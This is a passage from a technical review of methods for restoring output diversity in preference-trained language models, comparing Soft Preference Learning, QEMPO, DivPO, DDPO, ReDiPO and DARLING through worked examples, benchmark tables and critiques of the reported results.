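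*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also argues that the KL term does not cause collapse. In its account, maximizing expected reward creates the pressure to collapse and the KL term only opposes it, which is why β needs careful tuning. Its proposed fix divides each outcome's reward by that outcome's current probability, so that rare successes count for more.

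### Splitting the penalty in two

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, do blame the KL penalty, but they keep its usual direction and split it into two parts:

KL(π‖π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π)

H(π) is the entropy of the trained model's answers. H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, the average of −log π_ref over the trained model's answers. It is high when the model gives answers that the reference model finds unlikely. The ordinary penalty gives both parts the same weight, β. Slocum and colleagues' method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the entropy its own weight, α (unrelated to the α of the α-divergences):

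maximize over π:  E[ r(x, y) ] + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

As with DPO, there is an equivalent loss on pairs of responses that needs no reward model:

L = −E[ log σ( α log( π(y_w|x) / π(y_l|x) ) − β log( π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ) ]

Setting α = β gives back ordinary DPO. When people choose between two answers, and a share p of them prefers y, the optimum is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · p^(1/α)

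For example, suppose that 80% of people prefer one answer and 20% the other, and that the reference model gives the two equally often. Ordinary DPO with β = 0.1 raises these 4-to-1 odds to the tenth power, which gives 4^10, or about a million to one. Slocum and colleagues put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, and lower values give more extreme odds. The table keeps β at 0.1 and raises α. Its last column shows the result for two equally rewarded names when the reference model gives one of them fifty times as often.

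| α | Majority answer against minority answer | Majority's share | Astrid against Miriam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary DPO) | 1,048,576 to 1 | 99.9999% | 50 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% | 7 to 1 |
| 0.4 | 32 to 1 | 97% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 1.5 to 1 |

Doubling α cuts the odds in favor of the majority answer by a factor of a thousand, but the minority answer still gets only about one response in a thousand. Only α = 1 restores the 80/20 split, and the match is exact only because the reference model gave both answers equal probability.

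The second column alone doesn't make a case for splitting the penalty. The reference model is even there, so only the exponent on p matters, and ordinary DPO with β raised to 0.2, 0.4 or 1 would give the same odds. In the last column, DPO with a larger β would still leave Astrid fifty times as likely as Miriam, whereas Soft Preference Learning reduces the reference model's own skew. In principle, then, Soft Preference Learning can recover diversity that was missing before preference training began, which ordinary DPO can't do at any β when the answers are equally good.

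Slocum and colleagues are only partly right to blame the KL penalty for lost diversity, because the penalty contains an entropy term that protects diversity. Its other term, cross-entropy, ties the model to whatever skew the reference model has. Their method strengthens the entropy term relative to the cross-entropy term.

The optimum is also the ordinary DPO optimum raised to the power β/α and rescaled, so α/β acts as a sequence-level temperature. It flattens the probabilities of whole responses while keeping them in the same order. Ordinary sampling temperature flattens each token separately, which can garble long answers. However, a developer has to train a new model for each value of α, whereas anyone can change the sampling temperature without retraining.

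Flattening the reference model weakens the main source of knowledge about fluent writing. If the reference model assigns a clumsy response a probability a million times lower than a good one, then with α = 1 and β = 0.1 that factor shrinks to about four. Bad text must then be suppressed almost entirely by the reward, which is difficult because there are far more possible bad responses than good ones.

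### How Soft Preference Learning performed in chat

Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on the HH dataset with DPO and with Soft Preference Learning. They held β at 0.1 and tried values of α/β from 1 to 11. Training ran for 5,000 steps of eight pairs each and used LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. They then sampled 16 responses to each of 500 held-out prompts.

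They used three measures of quality:

- The win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 requests that mostly concern programming, software and business. GPT-4o mini judged the answers against those of an older GPT-4.
- The average score from a separate reward model trained on the HH dataset.
- The cross-entropy with the reference model, where lower is better.

They combined each of these with three measures of diversity, giving nine quality-diversity frontiers. The diversity measures were embedding distance and GPT-4o mini's separate ratings of how much responses disagree logically and how much their content differs. For DPO, they traced each frontier by raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 1.5. They also paired higher temperatures with three methods that exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, top-p keeps the smallest set whose total probability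 reaches a threshold, and min-p drops any token that is too unlikely compared with the most likely one.

Soft Preference Learning had a better quality-diversity tradeoff than DPO with temperature alone in all nine cases, and it beat every sampling method in six. In the other three, at least one sampling method did about as well or better without retraining. Slocum and colleagues describe min-p as a potentially competitive baseline.

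The nine comparisons are also not fully independent, because they all come from one model and one dataset. Three of them count closeness to the reference model as quality, so both original and broken answers would score badly on them. The reward model learned from the same kind of preferences as the models it scored, so Arena-Hard is the most independent check.

The experiment also lacks two useful baselines. One is DPO with a larger β, which the worked example suggests could produce much of the same softening. The other is Mistral-7B-Instruct before any further training. Without it, the results show that Soft Preference Learning loses less diversity than DPO for a given quality, but not whether it recovers any. (In separate mathematics tests, the method helped mainly on hard problems with many attempts.)

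Quality falls as α rises. Slocum and colleagues found that the method worked best somewhere between α = β and α = 1, so the setting that represents people's preferences in proportion wasn't the best in practice. They suggest noise in the data may be the reason. Raters of the HH dataset disagree 37% of the time, and much of this disagreement may be random. If so, exaggerating the majority's preference filters out some of the errors, as taking a vote would.

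Some decline is visible even at α/β = 2, the setting Slocum and colleagues use for their examples. Asked whether class divides people more than nationality does, the model quoted a muddled sentence that it attributed to page 34 of a book by Frantz Fanon. DPO at temperature 1.4 did worse on the same question, producing scraps of code and words run together. The two settings had similar diversity of political opinion, measured by how much ratings of agreement varied across 32 answers to each of 60 statements, so the comparison fairly illustrates the method's advantage. Slocum and colleagues say most responses still made sense even at α/β = 11, although GPT-4o mini rated the content of responses at the highest settings as less diverse.

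The text stayed coherent at α/β = 11, which is a little surprising given how far the formula flattens the reference model at that ratio. Training on 40,000 pairs with a small set of adjustable weights probably left the model well short of the theoretical optimum. If so, the useful setting of α may depend on how long training lasts.

An appendix adds f-DPO to the comparison. Slocum and colleagues trained seven versions on the same data, ranging from reverse KL to forward KL, and stopped there because anything further produced incoherent strings. They report that Soft Preference Learning always matches or beats the baselines, but they make this claim for all the baselines together and plot the results without tabulating them, so the size of its advantage over f-DPO isn't clear.

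### Maximizing entropy under a quality constraint

Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, turn the objective around. Instead of maximizing reward with a penalty, their method, QEMPO, maximizes diversity with a minimum standard of quality:

maximize over π:  H(π)   subject to   E[ r(x, y) ] ≥ R

R is the average reward that the RLHF optimum would earn. The solution is π(y) ∝ exp(λ r(y)), where λ is just large enough to meet the standard. The reference model has disappeared, so any two answers with equal rewards become equally likely. A variant called QEMPO-KL adds an upper limit on the KL divergence from the reference model. For training on pairs, the QEMPO loss is

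L = −E[ log σ( (1/λ) · log( π(y_w|x) / π(y_l|x) ) ) ]

QEMPO and QEMPO-KL have the same losses on pairs as Soft Preference Learning, although Pan and colleagues present their objective as different. QEMPO's loss is the Soft Preference Learning loss with α = 1/λ and β = 0. QEMPO-KL has two multipliers, λ₁ for quality and λ₂ for the KL limit, and collecting the terms of its loss gives the Soft Preference Learning loss with α = (1 + λ₂)/λ₁ and β = λ₂/λ₁. With the paper's settings, QEMPO has α = 0.004 and β = 0, and QEMPO-KL has α = 0.014 and β = 0.01.

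They trained four instruct checkpoints on UltraFeedback, a broad dataset of chat and reasoning preferences. Their "RLHF" baseline (β = 0.01) also trains on fixed pairs, so it is in effect DPO. To measure diversity, they sampled 16 answers to each MT-Bench question and 16 to its follow-up, then averaged scores for variety in wording, meaning and sentence structure. GPT-4o graded quality. Each cell below gives diversity, then quality.

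| Starting model | Before training | DPO | Soft Preference Learning | QEMPO | QEMPO-KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 41.29 / 6.00 | 40.36 / 6.30 | 42.71 / 6.29 | 42.90 / 6.54 | 42.52 / 6.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 41.29 / 5.32 | 41.79 / 5.68 | 43.63 / 5.15 | 43.77 / 5.82 | 44.10 / 5.55 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.33 / 7.78 | 36.95 / 7.90 | 40.75 / 7.82 | 38.72 / 7.92 | 38.34 / 7.96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.51 / 7.67 | 38.03 / 7.80 | 37.19 / 6.71 | 39.24 / 7.84 | 39.74 / 7.31 |

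QEMPO has higher diversity and quality than DPO on all four models. This table also includes the starting checkpoints, so we can tell whether QEMPO recovered diversity or only prevented its loss. QEMPO ends up more diverse than the starting checkpoint on three models and slightly less diverse on Llama 3.1 8B. If the diversity measure is a good one, QEMPO recovered some diversity on those three.

QEMPO's diversity gain is modest, at 1.2 to 2.5 points over DPO, which had itself reduced diversity by at most 1.5 points. On the two larger models, QEMPO and DPO differ in quality by 0.02 and 0.04, no more than the variation between runs, so it is fair to say that QEMPO loses no quality there, but not that it improves quality.

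This test of Soft Preference Learning, by a second team, gave mixed results. On Qwen2.5 7B, the method has by far the highest diversity, and its quality is close to DPO's. On Llama 3.1 8B, it is less diverse than DPO and more than a full point lower in quality. Pan and colleagues attribute the poor Llama result to the separation of entropy from cross-entropy, which they say makes training unstable. That explanation can't be right as it stands, because QEMPO-KL uses the same loss and does much better on the same model. The choice of α and β is the likelier cause, but Pan and colleagues report training settings only for the other methods. The result is still a warning that Soft Preference Learning can perform badly when its settings don't suit the model.

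The theory doesn't explain QEMPO's advantage well either. With 1/λ = 0.004, QEMPO's optimum would raise the worked example's 4-to-1 odds to the 250th power, whereas DPO with β = 0.01 raises them only to the 100th. QEMPO should therefore end up far more one-sided than DPO wherever people disagree. The paper proves that QEMPO has more entropy than QEMPO-KL, which in turn has more than RLHF, but the first proof requires λ to be no more than about 71 at these settings, and the experiments use 250. The loss also doesn't enforce the quality standard, because Pan and colleagues set λ by hand. The most likely explanation is that a single pass through the data at a low learning rate leaves every model close to its starting point. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by at most 0.11 points under QEMPO and QEMPO-KL.

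Pan and colleagues also varied 1/λ on the smallest Qwen model. Diversity ranged from 41.7 to 43.6 across the five settings and was always higher than DPO's, so the gain doesn't depend on one particular value. Quality was highest, at 6.54, at the setting they used in the main comparison. At three of the other four, it was within 0.04 of DPO's, which suggests that QEMPO usually increases diversity at equal quality. They didn't vary DPO's β in the same way.

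When training moved from fixed pairs to reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the entropy term raised entropy too far and the reward fell sharply. This happened because a model that earns no reward on a problem can still improve its loss by making its wrong answers more random. Applying the entropy term only to correct answers stabilized training. That works for mathematics, where a program can check each answer, but for stories or opinions a developer would have to rely on a reward model to select which answers receive the extra entropy.

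## Does choosing or weighting preference pairs by diversity recover it?

DPO learns only from pairs of responses, so developers can change what it teaches by changing the pairs, without changing the loss. Lanchantin and colleagues do this with DivPO (diverse preference optimization), which trains the model to prefer a rare good response to a common poor one. *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) proposed DDPO (diversified DPO), which gives more weight to pairs with an unusual winner. *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment* (Samuel, Chang and Iyyer, 2026) introduced the newest of the three methods, ReDiPO, which builds its pairs from responses of similar quality, some of them originally written by the base model.

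### How DivPO picks its pairs

For each training prompt, DivPO samples a pool of responses from the model and scores them with a reward model. A threshold, ρ, defines a good group and a poor group. If the scores run from 2 to 12 and ρ = 0.3, responses that score at least 9 are good and responses that score at most 5 are poor. DivPO takes the most unusual response in the good group as the winner and the least unusual one in the poor group as the loser, then trains with the ordinary DPO loss. At ρ = 0, only the best and worst responses qualify, so the method is the same as ordinary DPO. At ρ = 0.5, every response falls into one of the groups.

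Lanchantin and colleagues tried three definitions of an "unusual" response: low probability under the model, rare words, and a language model's picks of the most and least unusual responses. In a test on keywords for stories, the probability version produced 35% more unique words than the starting checkpoint, with a higher quality score. The word-frequency version produced 16% more unique words, and the version using a language-model judge produced only 2% more.

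The preferred response in each pair normally also has the higher reward, so training on these pairs encourages both quality and variety. But DivPO draws its pairs from the model's own samples, so it can't reinforce an answer that the starting checkpoint never produces.

### What DivPO's headline figures measure

The paper's abstract reports 45.6% more diverse personas, and increases in diversity of 74.6% for stories and 46.2% for general instructions. The first figure is hard to compare with the other two because it is in percentage points and they are relative increases.

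For the personas, Lanchantin and colleagues sampled 10,000 outputs from each model. They divided the number of different first names by the number of outputs in the required format, did the same for cities and occupations, and averaged the three results. Online DivPO, which keeps drawing new pairs from the model during training, scored 54.1%. This was 45.6 percentage points above online DPO's 8.5%, and more than six times as high. Offline DPO, which uses pairs sampled before training, was the stronger of the two DPO baselines, at 20.4%.

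Only 46% of outputs from the starting checkpoint, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, had a valid format, which makes its diversity score hard to compare with the others. The score divides the number of different names by the number of valid outputs. New names become rarer as sampling continues, so this favours a model with few valid outputs. Multiplying the score by the number of valid outputs gives the approximate number of different names. Both DivPO rows below use the word-frequency version.

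| Model | Valid outputs | Average diversity score | Different first names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 45.5% | 24.1% | 1,390 |
| Offline DPO | 99.3% | 20.4% | 2,280 |
| Online DPO | 99.99% | 8.5% | 1,160 |
| Offline DivPO | 98.7% | 45.0% | 4,900 |
| Online DivPO | 99.8% | 54.1% | 5,190 |

Offline DPO scores below the checkpoint but produces more different names, so its lower score is poor evidence of collapse. Online DPO did collapse, since it produced fewer different names than the checkpoint in more than twice as many valid outputs. DivPO clearly exceeds the checkpoint. Even if the checkpoint had kept producing new names at its average rate, it would have reached only about 3,040 with as many valid outputs as online DivPO.

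DivPO did recover diversity here, but the test was very easy. The models were trained and tested on the same prompt, so the experiment shows only that DivPO can flatten the distribution of answers to a prompt used in training. The quality checks were also undemanding, and probably wouldn't detect a made-up city. They covered the format and the score from a reward model, ArmoRM, which stayed between 0.134 and 0.142 for every model tested.

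DivPO's 74.6% gain in "story diversity" over DPO, at ρ = 0.3, comes from lists of keywords. Each model received a title and had to write five words that could appear in a story with that title, and the researchers counted the unique words in 16 such lists. DivPO's quality score was 6.4% lower than DPO's. Compared with the starting checkpoint, DivPO produced 13.6% more unique words and scored 39.6% higher on quality. Some of that quality gain may come from writing exactly five words more often, because lists of any other length scored zero.

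Lanchantin and colleagues also varied DPO's β and the checkpoint's sampling temperature in this test, and no baseline was more diverse than DivPO at the same quality. This strengthens the evidence for DivPO, because few papers on these methods vary β for the baseline.

To get full stories, they gave the keywords to the original Llama checkpoint, which then wrote a paragraph. The DivPO model itself wrote none of the stories, and most of its advantage disappeared:

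| Source of the keywords | Unique words in 16 stories | ArmoRM quality |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 766 | 0.1609 |
| DPO | 708 | 0.1638 |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.1 | 737 | 0.1625 |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.2 | 784 | 0.1603 |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.3 | 814 | 0.1600 |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.5 | 921 | 0.1528 |

At ρ = 0.3, DivPO's gain over DPO is 15%. No DivPO setting in the table beats the checkpoint on both unique words and quality, although the loss of quality is tiny at ρ = 0.2 and 0.3. A developer can adjust the trade-off between the two by changing ρ.

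General instructions are the most realistic of the three tests. The training prompts were 10,000 real user requests from the public WildChat collection, and the test prompts came from AlpacaEval. The 46.2% gain in unique words is relative to DPO's reduced count. The 2.4% improvement in win rate over DPO reported in the abstract is also relative, and amounts to one percentage point (42.3% against 41.3%) after correcting for length. The standard error on each uncorrected win rate is about 1.4 points, so a one-point difference could easily be chance. The uncorrected win rates differ by more, 42.5% against 38.8%, but this isn't conclusive either.

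At every setting of ρ from 0.1 to 0.4, DivPO produced more unique words than DPO and had at least as high a win rate after the length correction, so the result doesn't depend on a single setting. At ρ = 0.5, DivPO's win rate fell to 31%, and its answers became almost twice as long as at 0.4.

Length also helps explain why, at ρ = 0.4, DivPO was above the starting checkpoint on unique words but below it on entropy. Entropy here is summed over all the tokens in an answer, so longer answers tend to have higher entropy, and DivPO's answers were about 19% shorter than the checkpoint's. Dividing by average length puts DivPO's entropy about 11% above the checkpoint's. This rough correction suggests that DivPO's own results on general instructions show a small recovery of diversity as well as a prevented loss.

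### Giving unusual winners more weight

DDPO, as Samuel and colleagues describe it, keeps the winner of each preference pair but multiplies the pair's DPO loss by a diversity score, which is larger when the winning response is more unusual. Suppose again that 80% of people prefer one answer and 20% prefer another. In ordinary DPO, the majority answer wins four times as often, and the model learns a reward gap to match. If each win for the minority answer counts four times as much, the gap disappears and both answers keep the proportions they had in the reference model.

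When everyone prefers the same answer, no positive weight can reverse that preference. Many datasets contain each pair only once, so they have no opposing votes to rebalance. In those datasets, the weights mainly affect which pairs a model learns most from before training stops.

Chung and colleagues designed the method for creative writing and trained on stories written by people. According to The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range*, the method produced texts that were 23% more diverse, while a quality score based on Reddit's reward system fell by 5%. Human testers supported these findings. For the prompt "Why are you shaking, my love? You're king now," GPT-4o mostly wrote about nervous new rulers. The modified Llama 3.1 8B wrote stories ranging from a dark fantasy about bear princes to a supernatural tale set underwater.

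The human evaluation matters because automatic scores can fail to reflect what makes a story dull. But results on stories provide little evidence of how the same training affects a model's other abilities.

### Bringing back answers from the base model

Samuel and colleagues start from the problem that limits DivPO, which is that post-training can remove whole kinds of answer from the instruct model's samples. The base model still produces these answers, but often in a form that no assistant should use. ReDiPO therefore has the instruct model rewrite them. It builds its training data in five steps:

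1. Sample 16 responses to each prompt from the base model and 16 from the instruct model.
2. Have the instruct model rewrite each base response in its own style while keeping the content.
3. Remove responses that a language model judges unsafe, and those with a reward more than 15% below the instruct model's average for that prompt.
4. Score each remaining response by how far it is from its nearest neighbour: D(r) = 1 − (its highest cosine similarity to any other response).
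5. Pair responses whose rewards differ by no more than a limit, ε, and make the one with the higher D the winner. Keep the 25% of pairs with the largest gaps in D.

Under the nearest-neighbour score, a response counts as distinctive only if nothing else in the pool resembles it, so two copies of the same strange idea would both score close to zero.

One of the researchers checked 30 responses per model to see whether rewriting preserved the topic. It did so at least partly in 87% of cases for Llama 3.1 8B, 93% for Olmo 3 7B and 70% for Qwen3 4B. They attribute most of Qwen's failures to empty or incoherent base responses.

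They then trained each instruct checkpoint with ordinary DPO on these pairs, using LoRA, and tested it on NoveltyBench. The table gives the number of distinct answers out of ten. "Prompted" is the instruct checkpoint with an added instruction to be original or avoid obvious answers, averaged over three wordings.

| Model | Base | Instruct | Prompted | ReDiPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 8.78 | 2.56 | 3.75 | 6.00 |
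| Olmo 3 7B | 8.17 | 5.57 | 6.34 | 7.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.79 | 5.16 | 5.21 | 7.42 |

ReDiPO closes between 55% and 72% of the gap between the instruct and base models. The 95% confidence intervals are about ±0.3 to ±0.6, so the gains are too large to be explained by the choice of test prompts. They are also gains over the starting checkpoint, so they count as recovery in the strict sense. Closing the whole gap isn't a sensible goal, because the base model's count probably includes some answers that are distinct only because they are bad.

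Prompting takes much less compute than training, and it achieves about a third of ReDiPO's gain on Qwen and two fifths on Olmo, but almost none on Llama. The prompts may not be the best ones, because they ask for uncommon answers but each answer is generated separately, so the model could give the same uncommon answer every time.

ReDiPO's clearest loss of quality was on Llama, where IFEval accuracy fell from 0.743 to 0.684, meaning the model met every requirement on about 30 fewer of 500 prompts. Ordinary DPO and DivPO did worse in the same experiment, at 0.645 and 0.604, so the damage may come partly from the training setup. On Qwen, the MT-Bench score fell from 7.45 to 7.04, although the confidence intervals overlap. The other changes in MT-Bench, IFEval and Arena-Hard were small. Attack success on HarmBench, the share of harmful requests that a model carries out, fell slightly on all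 three models, but within the margin of error. ReDiPO therefore didn't noticeably harm safety here, but the evidence that it improved safety is weak.

Samuel and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately on Olmo. With pairs picked at random, the distinct count was 5.76, barely above the checkpoint's 5.57, so most of the gain depends on choosing winners by diversity. Using base responses without rewriting them gave 6.64, against 7.43 for the full method. They report no test of ReDiPO without base responses, so we can't tell how much of the recovery comes from the base model and how much from a better way of choosing pairs.

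The quality matching is also loose. Samuel and colleagues allow reward gaps of up to ε = 6. If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 6 means people would prefer the higher-scoring response about 99.8% of the time. The researchers caution that ε should be judged against the actual spread of scores, but the limit could still allow some clearly worse responses to be chosen for their distinctiveness. Removing the limit lowered the distinct count to 7.18 and changed MT-Bench by less than the margin of error. A limit of 1, with half of the pairs kept instead of a quarter, gave a distinct count of 7.17 and an MT-Bench score of 7.08, which looks equally good.

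All nine combinations of settings in the sweep beat the starting checkpoint, with distinct counts from 6.30 to 7.43. The size of the gain is a little less certain, because the main results use the setting with the highest NoveltyBench score in the sweep.

The published examples suggest that some sameness remains with ReDiPO. Samuel and colleagues asked Qwen ten times to invent a monster for a game about a child trapped underground. The instruct checkpoint gave six different names, all for translucent child spirits. ReDiPO gave ten different names, including ones for a creature of fractured glass and a spider that absorbs the void, but seven of them contain "Glimmer" or "Gloom". This resembles the hidden sameness that *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found in stories.

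### Does DivPO exceed its starting model in other experiments?

Samuel and colleagues also ran DPO and DivPO on their three models. An earlier paper, *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, reran DivPO and compared it with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a form of reinforcement learning that scores each response against others sampled for the same prompt. That paper also introduces DARLING, a method that rewards quality and diversity together. Both papers report NoveltyBench's counts of distinct responses.

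| Rerun | Starting checkpoint | Standard training | DivPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARLING paper, Llama 3.1 8B | 5.28 | 2.08 (GRPO) | 4.34 |
| Samuel and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 5.16 | 3.67 (DPO) | 4.97 |
| Samuel and colleagues, Olmo 3 7B | 5.57 | 5.17 (DPO) | 5.23 |
| Samuel and colleagues, Qwen3 4B | 2.56 | 2.56 (DPO) | 2.57 |

One reading is that DivPO limits the diversity lost in preference training but doesn't make a model more diverse than it was before training. The two Llama rows fit this well, since DivPO avoided 71% of the loss that GRPO caused and 87% of the loss that DPO caused. On Olmo and Qwen, DPO caused little or no loss for DivPO to prevent, so those two rows show only that DivPO adds no diversity of its own in that setup.

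As with forward KL, the extra diversity could mean only that the model learned less, so the quality results matter too. In the DARLING paper, GRPO raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate from 31.9% to 48.7%, and DivPO raised it to 43.5%. DivPO achieved 69% of GRPO's quality gain with 29% of its diversity loss. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, it achieved 88% of GRPO's gain. This looks better than stopping GRPO early, unless GRPO gains most of its quality before it loses much diversity, but nobody has reported that comparison.

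Samuel and colleagues' rerun is less informative about quality, because even ordinary DPO didn't improve it. On all three models, DPO's MT-Bench and Arena-Hard scores were no higher than the starting checkpoint's. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, DPO raised the AlpacaEval win rate by almost 18 points. DivPO is supposed to match DPO's gain in quality without its loss of diversity, so the rerun can't test whether DivPO matches that gain.

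The rerun also differs from the original in its prompts, its reward model and its use of LoRA. The paper sweeps ReDiPO's settings but not DivPO's ρ, which had a large effect in the original experiments, so DivPO might have done better with as much tuning.

The definition of "unusual" may explain part of the gap between DivPO and ReDiPO. In this rerun, DivPO ranked responses by their average token probability, and a response can have a low probability because of its wording while its content stays the same. Llama's ten answers to a request for one combat sport show the difference:

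| Model | Answers naming boxing | Different sports named |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 8 | 3 |
| DPO | 10 | 1 |
| DivPO | 8 | 3 |
| ReDiPO | 4 | 5 |

The DPO model wrote the same sentence ten times, with only one capital letter different. DivPO's answers used more varied phrasing than the instruct checkpoint's, but boxing was just as dominant. This is a single prompt that Samuel and colleagues chose, but the result is consistent with their average scores for Llama. An experiment that kept DivPO's pairing rule but replaced token probability with ReDiPO's embedding score would separate the effect of the diversity definition from the effect of the base model's answers.

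*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) provides evidence that DivPO can make a model more diverse than it was before training. The paper introduces MoDA, a reinforcement-learning method that gives one model several numbered roles and rewards good answers that differ between roles. On Qwen3 8B, the paper's strongest DivPO baseline scores 0.274 on embedding-based diversity, and MoDA scores 0.482. The paper reports that MoDA improved on the starting model by 155.5% across its diversity tasks. If these figures cover the same tasks, the starting model scored about 0.19, which puts DivPO roughly 45% above it. The same calculation for a version of the Vendi score puts the starting model at about 2.3, compared with 2.86 for DivPO.

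DivPO's quality didn't fall in that experiment either. MoDA's average accuracy on general-capability tests was 10.3 points above the starting model's and 7.0 points above DivPO's, so DivPO's was about 3 points above the starting model's. This evidence is indirect, and embedding distance doesn't measure the number of distinct answers. As the combat sports example shows, answers can name the same thing in different words, and embedding distance may partly reflect the wording. Even so, a 45% increase is hard to dismiss as no change.

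Together with DivPO's original results, this makes the "prevention only" reading too strong. DivPO far exceeded its starting checkpoint on personas and modestly exceeded it on keywords, two tasks whose training and test prompts were identical or followed the same template. It seems to do less when trained on a broad mixture of requests and tested on new ones. In all four reruns scored by distinct count, it finished near or below its starting point. That is probably the best guide to what a general-purpose assistant would gain, although the Qwen3 8B result leaves open the possibility of a better outcome.

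Every rerun comes from researchers with a newer method to promote, who have little reason to spend weeks tuning an old one. The DARLING paper is a partial exception because Lanchantin, Yu and Weston worked on both DARLING and DivPO. They had an interest in DARLING looking good, but they also knew how to run DivPO properly, so a clumsy implementation is unlikely to explain DivPO's count of 4.34. The count is also somewhat more credible because it is unfavourable to their own earlier method.

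Samuel and colleagues trained each model only once. Their confidence intervals come from resampling the test results, so they don't show how much results would vary between training runs. This matters little for ReDiPO's large gains, but the differences between DivPO and the starting checkpoints are too small to interpret without repeated runs.

### DDPO outside creative writing

Samuel and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B with DDPO, using 5,500 of DDPO's original story prompts and their human-written responses. They then built ReDiPO pairs for the same prompts and trained for the same number of steps. The table also includes the instruct and base models from their main experiment.

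| Measure | Instruct | ReDiPO | DDPO | Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct count | 2.56 | 5.88 | 6.83 | 8.78 |
| MT-Bench | 7.45 | 7.38 | 5.29 | 5.48 |
| IFEval accuracy | 0.817 | 0.817 | 0.566 | 0.349 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.288 | 0.287 | 0.198 | 0.195 |
| HarmBench attack success | 0.042 | 0.075 | 0.296 | 0.413 |

DDPO has the higher distinct count of the two methods, far above the starting checkpoint's. But it also moved the model most of the way back towards the base model, and the resulting MT-Bench score is no better than the base model's. The DDPO model complied with about 30% of harmful requests, compared with 4% for the instruct checkpoint. For a general assistant, these results would be unacceptable even with the added variety.

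Chung and colleagues designed DDPO for creative writing, and most of these benchmarks cover other kinds of request, so they are a somewhat unfair test of it. A model used only to write stories might not need to do well on them, though its deployer would still have to handle harmful requests.

We also can't tell from this experiment whether DDPO's weights caused either the gain or the damage. The instruct model wrote or rewrote the text in ReDiPO's pairs, while DDPO's pairs came from human writers with very different styles. Training on that human writing might have made the output more varied and less faithful to instructions with any weights, including equal ones. Ordinary DPO on the same human-written pairs would have isolated the effect of the weights, but the comparison doesn't include it.

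## Does rewarding diversity during reinforcement learning recover it?

A model keeps producing new answers during reinforcement learning, so a developer can reward variety as soon as the answers start to look alike. GRPO suits this well because it already samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares them. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* introduces DARLING (diversity-aware reinforcement learning), which adds a diversity score to that comparison. DQO and MoDA do the same, but they use different scores and protect quality in different ways.

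### How DARLING combines the two rewards

DARLING samples eight answers to each prompt, and a trained classifier compares them in pairs and groups those with the same meaning. An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that fall outside its group. For example, if two of four jokes about programming play on the word "bug" and the other two differ from every other joke, the "bug" jokes each have a diversity of 2/3 and the others each have a diversity of 1. A reward model scores each answer's quality, and DARLING multiplies that score by the answer's diversity. Training makes answers more likely if their product is above the average for the eight answers, and makes the rest less likely.

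To see what multiplying does, suppose six of the eight answers repeat one good idea, the seventh is a different good answer, and the eighth is odd and poor. Each of those six differs from two of the other seven, so its diversity is 2/7.

| Answer | Quality | Diversity | Product | Plain sum | Standardized sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common and good (six copies) | 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 1.19 | −0.14 |
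| Rare and good | 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.80 | 1.73 |
| Odd and poor | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 | 1.20 | −0.89 |

Ordinary GRPO would favour the common answer, which has the highest quality, but the combined rewards all favour the rare good answer. The plain sum also ranks the poor answer slightly above the common good one, because it gives an unusual answer the full bonus regardless of quality, whereas the product ranks the poor answer last.

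The last column adds the scores after subtracting the group's mean from each and dividing by the standard deviation, which puts quality and diversity on the same scale. This sum also ranks the poor answer last, which may be why the results were so close when the DARLING paper tested this kind of sum against multiplication. Adding gave a distinct count of 5.23 and a length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate of 53.2%, against 5.49 and 55.2% for multiplying. On creative writing in Arena-Hard, adding was ahead by 0.4 points, well within the margin of error. Multiplying avoids having to tune the weight of each reward, but it requires positive quality scores, because diversity makes the product worse when the quality score is negative.

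The product can still favor a low-quality odd answer over a better common one, though. In the example, an odd answer with a quality of 0.3 would score higher than the common answer with a quality of 0.9. The more copies of the common answer there are in the group, the lower the quality an odd answer needs to outscore it.

### Results on Llama 3.1 8B

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 10,000 WildChat prompts. Their main reinforcement-learning baselines were ordinary GRPO and GRPO-Unlikeliness, which gives more reward to responses that the model was unlikely to produce. EQ-Bench is a creative-writing benchmark that ranks models by pairwise comparisons judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-4o judged the other two quality benchmarks.

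| Model | Distinct count | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard, creative writing | EQ-Bench rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct checkpoint | 5.28 | 31.9% | 7.1% | 636 |
| GRPO | 2.08 | 48.7% | 61.1% | 659 |
| GRPO-Unlikeliness | 3.53 | 45.6% | 59.5% | 724 |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% | 68.8% | 905 |

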